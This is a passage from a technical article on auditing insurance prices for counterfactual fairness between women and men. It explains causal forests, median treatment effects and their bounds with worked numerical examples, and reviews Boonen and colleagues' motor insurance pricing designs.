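In the second half, the 30-euro difference should disappear on average, because those customers' data weren't used to choose the split. Each tree uses only half of its subsample to choose splits and the other half to estimate effects. But the forest draws and divides a new subsample for every tree, so over many trees every customer's data are used for both tasks.

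Honesty also helps Wager and Athey prove that, with enough data, the forest's errors follow a bell curve around zero, which lets them calculate confidence intervals. They consider this theory especially important for causal questions because each person has only one observed outcome, so researchers can't check an estimated effect against new data. However, the intervals reflect only sampling error. If the forest uses the wrong features, it can give a narrow interval around the wrong quantity.

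### Adjusting for the probability of treatment

Even in an honest tree, the treated and untreated people in a leaf may differ in other ways. Suppose an insurer charges men 500 euros in the city and 400 in the country, and charges women 20 euros more in both places. One leaf contains 100 women, 75 of them in the city, and 100 men, 25 of them in the city. The women pay 495 euros on average and the men 425. The difference is 70 euros, of which 50 come from where they live.

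Splitting the leaf by residence would solve the problem, but the tree's splitting criterion would give that split a score of zero because women pay 20 euros more in both places.

Athey and colleagues therefore adjust the data before growing the trees, a step they call local centring. For each person, they estimate the expected outcome m(X) and the probability of treatment e(X) from the person's features. They then subtract m(X) from the person's outcome and e(X) from the person's treatment. In the city, the expected price is 0.75 × 520 + 0.25 × 500 = 515 euros and the probability of being a woman is 0.75. In the country, they are 405 euros and 0.25.

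| People in the leaf | Number | Price minus expected price | A minus its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the city | 75 | +5 | +0.25 |
| Men in the city | 25 | −15 | −0.75 |
| Women in the country | 25 | +15 | +0.75 |
| Men in the country | 75 | −5 | −0.25 |

The third column is 20 times the fourth in every row, so regressing the third on the fourth gives an effect of 20 euros without a further split.

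In simulations with 10 features and 800 people, centring reduced the forest's mean squared error by 53% when there was confounding and the effect varied between people. When there was confounding but no true effect, it reduced the error by 76%. Without confounding, it increased the error by 2%. The usual software package, grf, estimates each person's m and e from trees that didn't use that person's data. Simulations in *Comprehensive Causal Machine Learning* (2024) suggest that this can leave some bias. Dividing the data into several parts and predicting each part from the others removed that bias.

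### Averaging over trees

A single tree depends heavily on which people happen to be in its subsample. Wager and Athey therefore grow many trees and average their estimates for a person with features x. Athey and colleagues instead use the trees to decide how much each person in the data should count towards the estimate for x, and then calculate the estimate once. With B trees, person i gets the weight

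$$\alpha_i(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ is in the same leaf as } x \text{ in tree } b\}}{\text{number of people in that leaf}}.$$

Suppose person i shares a leaf of four people with x in the first of three trees, is in a different leaf from x in the second, and shares a leaf of two with x in the third. Person i's weight is then (1/4 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 0.25. The denominators count only the people in the half of the data used to fill the leaves.

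Athey and Wager (2019), in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests*, combine these weights with the centred data. With the protected attribute as the treatment and the prediction as the outcome, their estimator is

$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(\hat Y_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)\big(A_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(A_i - \hat e(X_i)\big)^2}.$$

This is the slope of a weighted regression of the centred predictions on the centred attribute, in which people similar to x count most.

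### The leaf formula

Boonen and colleagues cite Athey and Wager and require honest splitting, but the formula they state is simpler. If L₁ is the set of women in a leaf and L₀ the set of men, the effect in leaf L is

$$\text{ITE}_L = \frac{1}{|L_1|}\sum_{i \in L_1} \hat Y_i - \frac{1}{|L_0|}\sum_{i \in L_0} \hat Y_i.$$

This is the women's average prediction minus the men's, with no adjustment for the probability of being a woman. In the leaf with the city and country customers, it gives 70 euros instead of 20. Wager and Athey's original causal forest used the same difference in averages. They considered a correction unnecessary because their trees had very small leaves, in which treated and untreated people should be nearly alike.

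The formula also gives one number for each leaf, whereas the standard estimator gives one for each person. A customer falls into a different leaf in every tree, so no single leaf gives her estimate. Boonen and colleagues summarise the model by the median of all the leaf values. Each value is a difference between the averages of two groups of people, although they call it an individual treatment effect.

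### Same features, different people

Suppose that everyone in a leaf has exactly the same features x. Every woman in it receives the prediction f(x, 1) and every man f(x, 0), so the leaf formula gives

$$D(x) = f(x, 1) - f(x, 0).$$

This is the same-features contrast. The standard estimator gives an average of such contrasts if the forest has all the features that the prediction rule uses. Each person's prediction is then f(Xᵢ, 0) + AᵢD(Xᵢ), and the expected prediction for people with the same features is f(Xᵢ, 0) + e(Xᵢ)D(Xᵢ). Subtracting the second from the first gives

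$$\hat Y_i - m(X_i) = \big(A_i - e(X_i)\big)\,D(X_i).$$

If the estimates of m and e are exact, substituting this into the estimator gives

$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(A_i - e(X_i)\big)^2\, D(X_i)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(A_i - e(X_i)\big)^2}.$$

Both versions of the forest compare different people who have the same record, rather than one person's factual and counterfactual predictions. The result includes no counterfactual features.

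In their supplement, Kusner and colleagues illustrate the distinction with the equation X = A + U and the counterfactually fair predictor λU. Two people with the same features x but different attributes a and a′ have U = x − a and U = x − a′, so their predictions differ by λ(a′ − a). The supplement prints this difference with the opposite sign.

The toy model, X = 100A + U, shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose the insurer charges one euro per kilometre and is considering three rules. Our customer drives 500 kilometres and would drive 400 as a man. The table compares her price in euros with what she would pay as a man and with what an actual man who drives 500 kilometres would pay.

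| Pricing rule | Her price | Her price as a man | Price of a man who drives 500 km | Counterfactual effect | Same-features contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | 400 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| X − 100A | 400 | 400 | 500 | 0 | −100 |
| X + 50A | 550 | 400 | 500 | 150 | 50 |

Only the second of the three rules is counterfactually fair, but an auditor who mistook the contrast for the counterfactual effect would reject it and approve the first. For the third rule, the contrast has the correct sign but is only a third the size of the counterfactual effect.

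The contrast is 100 euros too low in every row, for a reason that applies to any rule. For a woman, whose recorded features are X(1), adding and subtracting f(X(1), 0) gives

$$\underbrace{f(X(1),1) - f(X(0),0)}_{\text{counterfactual effect}} = \underbrace{f(X(1),1) - f(X(1),0)}_{\text{same-features contrast}} + \underbrace{f(X(1),0) - f(X(0),0)}_{\text{effect through the features}}.$$

Each rule charges one euro per kilometre, and being a woman adds 100 kilometres, so the last term is always 100 euros. The second rule subtracts 100 euros from women's prices to cancel it, and the contrast measures only the subtraction. The two quantities agree when the attribute doesn't affect the features the rule uses, or when its effects on those features cancel out. Otherwise the contrast measures only the direct effect at the recorded features and can't show whether the rule is counterfactually fair.

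### Leaves with mixed features

Real leaves seldom contain people with identical features, so the leaf formula mixes the same-features contrast with any difference between the women's and men's features in the leaf. Suppose the insurer uses the first rule, which charges one euro per kilometre and ignores sex. Women's distances follow a bell curve around 550 kilometres and men's around 450, both with a standard deviation of 100. There are no confounders, and there are as many women as men. The formula's result then depends on how finely the tree splits by distance.

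| Leaves | Women's average price minus men's (euros) |
|---|---|
| One leaf with everyone | 100 |
| Two leaves, split at 500 km | 37 in each |
| Four leaves, split at 400, 500 and 600 km | 20, 8, 8 and 20 |
| A separate leaf for each distance | 0 |

Only the tree without splits gives the counterfactual effect of 100 euros. As the leaves get smaller, the estimate falls towards the same-features contrast of zero. More data makes this problem worse if the auditor uses it to grow finer trees. The values in between depend on the minimum leaf size, a software setting that has nothing to do with fairness. The standard estimator gives zero for every tree in the table, because centring by distance removes all the variation in price. Zero is the correct same-features contrast, but it is not the counterfactual effect.

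The same calculation explains a nonzero leaf value for a rule that doesn't use the protected attribute A. Changing A in the input can't change such a rule's prediction, so the same-features contrast is zero for everyone. The leaf value must come from differences between the women's and men's features in the leaf, or from inputs to the rule that the forest didn't have.

### Known prediction rules

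An auditor who can run the prediction rule doesn't need a forest to find the same-features contrast. The hasty audit from the toy model, which changes only A, computes it exactly with two queries per person. It has no sampling error and requires no leaf size or random seed. It works even for a record that no man in the data shares, although the rule's predictions for such records may not be sensible.

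The auditor can also check the forest in a way that is not possible in a drug trial, by calculating the exact contrast D(x) for every customer and measuring how far the forest's estimates are from it.

A forest is more useful to someone who cannot run the rule, such as a regulator with a list of customers and the prices they paid. The regulator can estimate the contrast by comparing similar customers if the list includes the features the prices depend on and contains women and men with similar features. In *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?*, Rehill (2024) reviewed 133 applied papers, of which 72 relied on observed features to deal with confounding. Only 23 papers reported checking that treated and untreated people overlapped, which Rehill thinks should be a basic part of any such study.

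### Which features to condition on

A causal forest can estimate an average counterfactual effect if the auditor chooses its features differently. They must include enough confounders Z to account for every common cause of the attribute and the features behind the prediction, and they must exclude everything that the attribute affects. With the assumptions of consistency, overlap and no hidden common causes,

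$$E[\hat Y \mid A = 1, Z = z] - E[\hat Y \mid A = 0, Z = z] = E[\hat Y(1) - \hat Y(0) \mid Z = z].$$

The forest estimates the left-hand side, which compares the recorded predictions of women and men with the same confounders. The right-hand side is their average counterfactual effect. The mediators still differ between the women and the men, as they should, because that difference is part of the effect.

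There are no confounders in the toy model, so the auditor can compare the two groups directly. If women drive 550 kilometres on average and men 450, the first rule gives a difference of 550 − 450 = 100 euros. The second gives 450 − 450 = 0 and the third 600 − 450 = 150. These are the counterfactual effects in the table of three rules. Adding distance to the forest's features would change them to 0, −100 and 50.

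Wager and Athey call this requirement unconfoundedness. Among people with the same features, the two potential outcomes must not depend on whether they received the treatment. Conditioning on distance violates this requirement because, under the second rule, women who drive 500 kilometres have a lower U than men who drive the same distance, so the women would pay less than those men even if they were men themselves.

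This condition is easier to meet in a typical application. *Visible or Covert?* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026) studies whether ticket inspectors on Swiss buses catch more fare evaders in uniform or in plain clothes. From 178,686 inspection records, it estimates that wearing a uniform reduces the number caught by 0.156 an hour, or about 26% of the average. The forest used earlier inspection activity and features of the bus line and its surroundings, such as the share of residents with a travelcard, none of which can be changed by an inspector's choice of clothes today. The company could also have assigned the clothes differently, so the treatment has a clear date, unlike sex in an insurer's records.

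Boonen and colleagues' forest splits people by the features in the insurance data. For one of their two data sets, they list the driver's bonus-malus level (a discount or surcharge based on past claims), the type and value of the car, and the population density where the driver lives. Sex may affect all of these. If it does, the forest removes some of the effect it is supposed to measure, and smaller leaves bring the result closer to the same-features contrast. Population density is the least clear because, like place of residence in the earlier example, it could be a confounder or a mediator, and the forest can't distinguish the two.

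The features used for centring can differ from those used for splitting. Athey and Wager point out that good estimates of m and e already remove the confounding, so the trees can split only on features that might change the size of the effect. In Rehill's review, only seven papers clearly specified different features for the two tasks. An auditor of counterfactual fairness could centre using all the confounders and split only on those of particular interest, such as age. Neither set may include a feature that the protected attribute affects.

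If sex affects every recorded feature and has no confounders, the forest has no features left to split on. It then gives everyone the same estimate, the difference between the average predictions for women and men, which an auditor could calculate without a forest.

### Averages within groups

Even with the right features, a causal forest estimates conditional average effects rather than individual ones. Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Fairness Implications of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Machine Learning Methods*, note that estimates of varying effects are conditional averages in practice. The forest gives each person an estimate, but two people with the same features always get the same one.

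A spread in a causal forest's estimates does not prove that the group averages differ. Athey and Wager analysed simulated data, based on a real study, about 10,391 pupils at 76 US schools. The treatment encouraged pupils to believe that intelligence can develop. The forest's estimates varied between pupils, so they tested whether the variation was real. One test compared the average effect in pupils with above-median estimates with the average effect in the rest, and another measured how well the estimates predicted differences in the effect. Neither test showed statistically significant variation once they accounted for correlated results among pupils at the same school. Rehill also warns that a histogram of estimates can't separate real variation from noise around a constant effect.

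Even perfect estimates of the group averages would not determine the individual effects. When distance is correctly left out, the forest estimates an effect of 50 euros for each of the five women in the small data set from the discussion of ranks. For the woman who drives 450 kilometres, the true effect is 100 euros if people keep their ranks when their sex changes. If the ranks reverse, she would drive 650 kilometres as a man, so being a woman lowers her price by 100 euros. The forest's estimate for her is 50 euros in both cases.

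## The median effect and what it leaves out

A causal forest produces many estimates, but a regulator usually wants one number for the whole model. Boonen and colleagues use the median, the middle value in a sorted list, because individual effects in real data are often asymmetric and a few extreme values can distort an average. Suppose that being a woman adds 10 euros to the price for 99 customers, and 10,000 euros for one customer whose rare car makes the model's predictions erratic. The median effect is 10 euros, while the average is about 110 euros, which is not the effect for any customer.

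The phrase "median effect" can refer to several quantities, however, and a median of zero doesn't show that a model is fair.

### Four quantities with similar names

An auditor can calculate the average effect by averaging the individual effects, taking the difference between the two average prices, or averaging the leaves' effects weighted by leaf size. All three methods give the same result. With medians, they can give different results, as an example with nine invented customers in three leaves shows.

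| Leaf | Price as a man (euros) | Price as a woman (euros) | Individual effect (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 360 | 60 |
| 2 | 310 | 350 | 40 |
| 3 | 320 | 390 | 70 |
| 3 (six more customers) | 330, 340, 360, 400, 410, 420 | The same | 0 each |

If the forest estimates the average effect in each leaf perfectly, its estimates are 60, 40 and 10 euros. The estimate for leaf 3 is 10 euros because its seven people have a total effect of 70 euros.

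| Quantity | Calculation | Result (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Median of individual effects | Middle of the nine effects | 0 |
| Difference between group medians | Median price as women (360) minus median price as men (340) | 20 |
| Median of conditional averages | Middle of the nine customers' leaf averages | 10 |
| Median over leaves | Middle of 10, 40 and 60 | 40 |

Only the median of individual effects shows whether sex changes the price for the customer in the middle. The difference between group medians compares the middle price in one list with the middle price in another, and those prices may belong to different people. Addanki and Bhandari (2024), in *Limits of Approximating the Median Treatment Effect*, note that much research estimates this difference because it is easier. With real data, an auditor would have to compare actual women with actual men, so confounding or selection could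 also distort the difference.

### Counting leaves or counting people

Boonen and colleagues take the median over leaves, which gives every leaf the same weight regardless of size. Suppose three leaves contain 10, 10 and 980 people, with effects of 50, 40 and 0 euros. The median over leaves is 40 euros, although the median over people is zero. The opposite error is more serious. If the effects were 0, 0 and 50 euros, the median over leaves would be zero even though 980 of the 1,000 customers paid 50 euros more as women.

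The result also depends on how many leaves the tree has. In the first example, dividing the large leaf into two leaves of 490 people each gives the values 50, 40, 0 and 0, with a median of 20 euros. Dividing it into three gives a median of zero, although nobody's price has changed. A causal tree looks for splits that separate different effects, so it has little reason to divide a large group in which everyone has the same effect. Such a group may count for less than it should.

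An auditor can correct this by counting each leaf's value once for every person in the leaf. This gives the median of conditional averages, which can still differ from the median individual effect. In leaf 3 of the nine-customer example, the average effect is 10 euros even though six of the seven people have an effect of zero.

### Same prices, different medians

Knowing both price distributions perfectly isn't enough to determine the median of individual effects. Suppose three people would pay 0, 10 and 20 euros as women. As men, they would pay the same three prices, but who pays which price might change.

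| Prices as men of the people who pay 0, 10 and 20 as women | Individual effects | Median effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 0 | −10, −10, +20 | −10 |
| 20, 0, 10 | −20, +10, +10 | +10 |

The average effect and the difference between group medians are zero in every row. Data on more customers wouldn't help, because the auditor would still see each of them under only one sex.

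Addanki and Bhandari prove a general version of this for outcomes with a limited number of values. Their main example has two values and can describe an insurer that would refuse two thirds of its applicants if all were women and one third if all were men. One possibility is that a third of applicants would be refused either way, a third only as women and a third never. The effect is then zero for two thirds of applicants, so the median is 0. Another possibility is that two thirds would be refused only as women and the other third only as men, which makes the median 1. No experiment that observes each person under only one treatment can distinguish these two populations, even if the researcher chooses each assignment after seeing the earlier results.

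Since the exact median is out of reach, Addanki and Bhandari ask how close an estimate can get, measured by its position in the sorted list of effects. In the insurance example, an auditor who answers 0 could be wrong by one sixth of the list, because in the second population the zero point lies one third of the way up instead of halfway. Answering 1 carries the same risk. No method can guarantee a smaller error for these refusal rates. For outcomes with k possible values, the corresponding limit in the hardest cases is

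$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2k-3}{2k-1}.$$

The worst-case limit on the error is 1/6 for two possible values, 0.3 for three and about 0.45 for ten. An error of 0.5 would allow any position in the list, so with many possible values there is almost no guarantee in the worst case. Other distributions allow a better estimate, and Addanki and Bhandari give a fast algorithm that calculates the limit for any pair of distributions.

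### Bounds on the distribution of effects

The two price distributions rule out some values of the median effect. Suppose 70% of people would pay at most 400 euros as women, and 50% would pay at least 450 euros as men. These percentages add up to 120%, so at least 20% of people belong to both groups, and being a woman lowers their price by at least 50 euros.

The general bounds repeat this reasoning for every possible price. Let F₁(y) be the share of people who would pay at most y under A = 1. The share with an individual effect of at most δ is then no lower than L(δ) and no higher than U(δ), where

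$$\begin{aligned}
L(\delta) &= \max\Big\{0,\ \sup_y\big[F_1(y) - \Pr(\hat Y(0) < y - \delta)\big]\Big\}, \\
U(\delta) &= 1 + \min\Big\{0,\ \inf_y\big[F_1(y) - \Pr(\hat Y(0) < y - \delta)\big]\Big\}.
\end{aligned}$$

Here sup and inf mean the highest and lowest values that the expression reaches or approaches as y varies. The bounds come from a question Andrey Kolmogorov asked about the sum of two random quantities. Makarov and Rüschendorf answered it independently in 1982, and Fan and Park applied the version for differences to treatment effects in 2010.

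Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, found that Fan and Park's lower bound is valid but not always the best possible. Fan and Park's formula subtracts the share of people who would pay *at most* y − δ under A = 0, but it should subtract the share who would pay *less than* y − δ. This makes no difference for continuous prices, but it matters when many people have exactly the same outcome. Zhang and Richardson give an example with three outcomes, which could be an insurer's price bands.

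| Price band | Share of people as men | Share of people as women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% |

An effect of −2 means that a person would be in band 2 as a man and band 0 as a woman. Half of the people would be in band 2 as men, and 70% would be in band 0 as women, so between 20% and 50% have this effect. Fan and Park's lower bound on this share is zero. The same formulas give the rest of the table.

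| Individual effect | Fan and Park's lower bound | Corrected lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| −1 or lower | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| 0 or lower | 40% | 70% | 100% |

The corrected bounds show that at least 70% of people have an effect of zero or lower, so an auditor can conclude that the median isn't positive. Fan and Park's lower bound of 40% doesn't rule out a positive median. The corrected bounds still don't show whether the median is zero or negative, because the share of people with an effect of −1 or lower could be above or below 50%.

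Each bound is the best possible for one value of δ, but in general no single population reaches all of them. The lower bounds together therefore don't describe a possible distribution of effects.

### Limits on the median itself

The bounds also give a range for the median. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (Du and Li, 2026) describes how to find the lowest possible median. The method takes the lower half of the prices under A = 1, including the middle one if the number is odd, and matches them in order with equally many of the highest prices under A = 0. The largest of the resulting effects is the lower limit. For the three people above, this matches 0 with 10 and 10 with 20, so the median can't be below −10 euros. Reversing the roles of the two sexes gives the upper limit of 10 euros.

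The five women in the small data set from the discussion of ranks pay 425, 450, 475, 500 and 525 euros. As men, they would pay 325, 375, 425, 475 and 525 euros in some order. The residual method, rank matching and reversed ranks all give a median effect of 50 euros, but this agreement is misleading, because Du and Li's matching shows that the median could be anywhere from 0 to 100 euros.

If both price distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, the limits on the median are

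$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 \pm 1.35\,\sigma,$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average prices under A = 1 and A = 0. In the toy model with an average distance of 550 kilometres for women and 450 for men, the average prices are 475 and 425 euros, with a standard deviation of 50. The average effect is exactly 50 euros, but the median could be anywhere from −17 to 117 euros. This range assumes that the auditor knows both price distributions exactly.

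Additional information about people can narrow such ranges. Lee (2023), in *Partial Identification and Inference for Conditional Distributions of Treatment Effects*, notes that calculating the bounds separately for people with different features and then averaging them gives tighter bounds if the features are related to the outcomes. Suppose the three people who pay 0, 10 and 20 euros represent three towns, and that women and men in the same town all pay the same price. Then only the first pairing remains, and everyone's effect is zero. *Predicting the Distribution of Treatment Effects* (2024) shows how to use features so that the bounds stay valid, though wider, even if the model behind the adjustment is wrong. An audit must use only features that the protected attribute doesn't affect, like the confounders in the causal forest.

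Hidden confounding makes the ranges wider, because the auditor no longer knows the two price distributions. Lee shows that bounds still exist but are often too wide to be informative. Bounds can be wide even without hidden confounding. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), the Fan and Park bounds imply that between 28% and 96% of borrowers have a positive individual effect, so the median borrower's effect might or might not be positive.

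### Testing the median in an experiment

Du and Li's method estimates these limits from a randomised experiment, with an allowance for chance. To test whether the median effect among treated people could be as low as some value c, it proceeds as follows:

1. Assume the case most favourable to that hypothesis: the treated people with the highest outcomes have infinitely large effects, and everyone else in the treated group has an effect of c.
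2. Subtract these assumed effects from the treated people's outcomes.
3. Compare the result with the control group, using the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic).
4. Reject c if random assignment would rarely produce such a large gap.

The remaining values of c give a lower limit for the median. The same procedure works for any other quantile, such as the effect that 80% of people don't exceed. Du and Li combine the limits for the treated and control groups into limits for everyone. They prove that, with enough data, these limits are at least as close to the truth as the best possible bounds from the two outcome distributions.

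In an experiment that randomly assigned 2,200 people to vocabulary or mathematics training, the new method showed with 90% confidence that the median effect of vocabulary training on the vocabulary score was at least −3 points, or −2 after adjusting for scores on an earlier test. A version of the test with the older Wilcoxon statistic gave no lower limit for the median. The new method also showed that at least a fifth of the participants gained one point or more. So even a large experiment can show that some people benefit without settling whether the median effect is positive.

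Du and Li's method covers only completely randomised experiments, and they leave observational studies to future work. The method would suit an experiment that randomised the names on job applications, but no one assigns sex or race at random. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) allows observational data if the researcher knows each person's probability of treatment, but an auditor would have to estimate each customer's probability of being a woman.

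### When the median is determined

The ambiguity disappears if the auditor can run the prediction rule and knows each person's counterfactual features. The auditor can then compute both predictions for each person, subtract one from the other, and take the median of the differences.

In practice, the counterfactual features come from an assumption, such as rank preservation or the equation X = 100A + U. If the assumption is wrong, the auditor gets a precise median that doesn't describe the real population.

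Sometimes a much weaker condition is enough. Zhang and Richardson (2025), in *Individual Treatment Effect*, point out that the distribution of effects is fully determined if everyone has the same outcome under one treatment. For instance, if the insurer charged every man 400 euros, each woman's effect would be her own price minus 400. The median same-features contrast is also exact for a known rule, but it leaves out any effect through the features.

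An auditor who draws several possible counterfactual records for each person should calculate the median effect across all people within each draw, then report how much it varies between draws. Averaging each person's draws first can give the wrong median. Suppose every customer independently has a 60% chance of an effect of zero and a 40% chance of an effect of 100 euros. Averaging the draws gives 40 euros for every customer, and therefore a median of 40. But in a large population, about 60% of customers have an effect of zero, so the actual median is zero.

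### What a median of zero hides

Suppose an auditor knows exactly how sex affects each person's price. Of 100 people, 40 have an effect of −200 euros, 20 have zero and 40 have +200 euros. The median effect is zero, although sex changes the price by 200 euros for 80 people. The average is also zero, because the positive and negative effects cancel. The mean absolute effect, which ignores the signs, is 160 euros. The next table compares this population with three others.

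| Effects among 100 people (euros) | Median | Average | Mean absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 at −200, 20 at 0, 40 at +200 | 0 | 0 | 160 |
| 51 at 0, 49 at +200 | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| 49 at 0, 51 at +5 | 5 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

No one in the third row has a negative effect, so nothing cancels. The median is zero because fewer than half of the people have a nonzero effect, and the size of those effects doesn't change it. Leaving out extreme values is useful if they are errors, as they may be for the customer with the rare car. But if 49 people really would pay 200 euros more as women, an audit should find them. The last row has the only nonzero median, yet its effects are far smaller than those in the two rows above it.

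A median effect of zero is necessary for counterfactual fairness but not sufficient. A nonzero median shows that the model is unfair by this standard, provided it is the true median of individual effects. If it is +50 euros, for example, at least half of the people would pay at least 50 euros more under A = 1 than under A = 0.

Boonen and colleagues warn that the median may mislead because it doesn't show skewness, several peaks or heavy tails, so they also plot the full distribution of their estimates. A plot of leaf values can still miss effects that cancel within a leaf. If the second population in the table formed a single leaf, the plot would show one point at zero. An auditor who has individual effects can avoid this cancellation by using measures such as the mean absolute effect, but these also depend on how the two predictions are paired. For the three people who pay 0, 10 and 20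 euros, the mean absolute effect is zero with the first pairing and about 13 euros with the other two.

### Uncertainty about the median and about one person

A confidence interval for the median effect shows how precise the estimate of the median is. It can differ greatly from a prediction interval for the individual effect, which is meant to contain a given share of people's effects, such as 95%.

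Suppose the 100 people with effects of −200, 0 and +200 euros are a random sample from a large portfolio, and the auditor knows their effects exactly. A standard 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the 40th to the 61st value in the sorted list, which here is −200 to +200 euros. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, it runs from about the 4,902nd to the 5,099th value, all of which are zero. A 95% prediction interval for one person still has to run from −200 to +200, because 40% of people have each of those effects. Zhang and Richardson similarly note that the confidence interval for the average effect shrinks to a point as the sample grows, but the prediction interval for an individual generally doesn't.

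These confidence intervals cover only sampling error. If the auditor has estimated the counterfactual features, the intervals should also reflect errors in that estimate. The auditor can account for these errors by, for example, repeating the whole procedure on random resamples of the data. Resampling doesn't reveal a wrong assumption about the pairing, so the auditor should report the bounds separately.

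Zhang and Richardson construct a simple 95% prediction interval without any assumption about the pairing. They use two intervals, each of which contains 97.5% of the outcomes under one treatment. In the toy model, these are 363 to 587 euros for prices as women and 313 to 537 euros for prices as men. The prediction interval for the difference therefore runs from 363 − 537 = −174 euros to 587 − 313 = 274 euros.

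Bodik (2025), in *Cross-World Assumption and Refining Prediction Intervals for Individual Treatment Effects*, assumes a value for ρ, the correlation between the two potential outcomes among people with the same features. The resulting intervals are often less than a third as wide as those of competing methods. Silva used this kind of correlation to show how little we can learn from the data about a person's counterfactual. The table applies Bodik's assumption to the toy model and, in every row except the last, also assumes that the two prices follow a joint bell curve.

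| Correlation ρ | Median effect (euros) | 95% prediction interval (euros) | Share of people who pay less as women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 to 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50 | −48 to 148 | 16% |
| 0 | 50 | −89 to 189 | 24% |
| −1 | 50 | −146 to 246 | 31% |
| No assumption | −17 to 117 | −174 to 274 | 0% to 62% |

The median is 50 euros for every correlation, because a joint bell curve makes the effects symmetric around their average. The last row shows that the median does depend on the shape of the joint distribution, so an auditor who gets the same median at several correlations can't conclude that it is reliable. The prediction interval depends on both the shape and the correlation, and the data don't determine either of them.

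Conformal methods build prediction intervals from a model's errors on data it wasn't trained on. To estimate the price our customer would pay as a man, an auditor could fit a model to some of the men, measure its errors on the other men and choose a margin that covers 95% of those errors. If confounders are distributed differently among women and men, the auditor gives more weight to men whose confounder values are common among women. In the toy model, which has no confounders, the resulting interval for her price as a man is about 327 to 523 euros. Her actual price is 450 euros, so the interval for her individual effect is −73 to 123 euros. Intervals built this way contain the true effect for about 95% of women overall, but they may miss it more often for women who drive unusually far.

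Zhang and Richardson note that their simple interval resembles the "naive" one in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, and that the numerical experiments in that paper assume the two potential outcomes are independent. In an audit, independence would mean that knowing a person's price as a woman would not help predict their price as a man, which is implausible when one pricing rule produces both prices.

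For yes-or-no decisions, prediction intervals are often useless without further assumptions. Suppose an insurer would refuse between 5% and 95% of people if they were all women, and also between 5% and 95% if they were all men. Zhang and Richardson's results imply that the only valid 95% interval then runs from −1 to 1, which includes every possible effect.

When a treatment affects few people, the prediction interval for an individual's effect can contain only zero even though the average effect is clearly not zero. Zhang and Richardson simulate a trial with 50,000 people in which a treatment cures 3%, harms 1% and has no effect on the other 96%. The estimated average effect is about 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 2.2, but the 95% prediction interval contains only zero because more than 95% of people are unaffected. If the treatment were sex and the outcome were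 refusal of insurance, the decision would depend on sex for 4% of applicants, which would violate counterfactual fairness because it requires that no applicant's decision depend on sex.

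## A test on motor insurance prices

Boonen and colleagues introduced the median effect to compare ways of making motor insurance prices fairer to women and men. They tested seven pricing designs, and a combination of two of them, on two French data sets. Several designs had a median effect close to zero. For three of them, this follows almost entirely from leaving sex out of the final price, and is little evidence of whether other features act as proxies for sex.

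### The data and the seven designs

The larger data set has 100,000 third-party liability policies, for which the study predicts the cost of material damage. The listed features are the bonus-malus level, the type and value of the car, and the population density where the driver lives. The smaller data set has 17,001 policies, with total claims from 2003 and 2004 and features such as the driver's job, the age of the vehicle and how often the customer pays. The price is the expected cost of claims, without expenses or profit.

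The study fitted six of the seven designs twice, once with generalised linear models, which actuaries have long used, and once with XGBoost, which adds up the results of many small decision trees ("boosted trees"). The seventh is a neural network. The last column of the table below shows whether two customers with the same features but different sexes can get different prices.

| Design | How it sets the price | Can sex change the price at fixed features? |
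|---|---|---|
| Full model | Predicts from the features and sex | Yes |
| Without sex | Predicts from the features alone | No |
| Orthogonal | Subtracts the average for the customer's sex from each feature and predicts from the residuals | Yes |
| Discrimination-free | Averages the full model's prices for the customer as a woman and as a man, weighted by each sex's share of the portfolio | No |
| Barycenter | Averages the customer's price from the full model with the price at the same rank in the other sex, using the same shares | Yes |
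| Synthetic control | Predicts from the features alone, after adjusting the claims it learns from | No |
| Two-branch network | Learns with a penalty for differences between factual and counterfactual predictions | Yes |

### Synthetic control and the two-branch network

Economists use synthetic control to study events such as a new law in one state. They combine other states into a weighted average that resembled this state before the law, and compare the two afterwards. Boonen and colleagues do this with customers. For a woman with features x, they look for weights w on the men in the data that minimise

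$$\Big(x - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big)^{\!\top} V \Big(x - \sum_j w_j x_j\Big),$$

where V gives more importance to the features that best predict risk. The same weights applied to the men's claims give her counterfactual claim. The model then learns from the average of her actual and counterfactual claims. If she claimed 500 euros and the weighted men claimed 300, it learns from a claim of 400 euros.

Researchers can use data from before a law took effect to check whether the weighted average resembles the state. Sex has no such earlier period, so Boonen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check their counterfactual claims this way. The method also holds the other risk factors constant, so it estimates what a man with a given woman's features would claim and leaves out any effect of sex on those features.

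The two-branch network processes each person's actual record and a counterfactual one, for example with the sex entry flipped, through shared layers. One branch then predicts from the actual record and the other from the counterfactual one. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(Y_i - f^{\text{real}}(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f^{\text{real}}(x_i) - f^{\text{counterfactual}}(x_i')\big)^2.$$

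The first term penalises prediction errors and the second penalises differences between the two branches. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. The researchers used cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of training, to choose λ = 5 for the larger data set and λ = 1 for the smaller.

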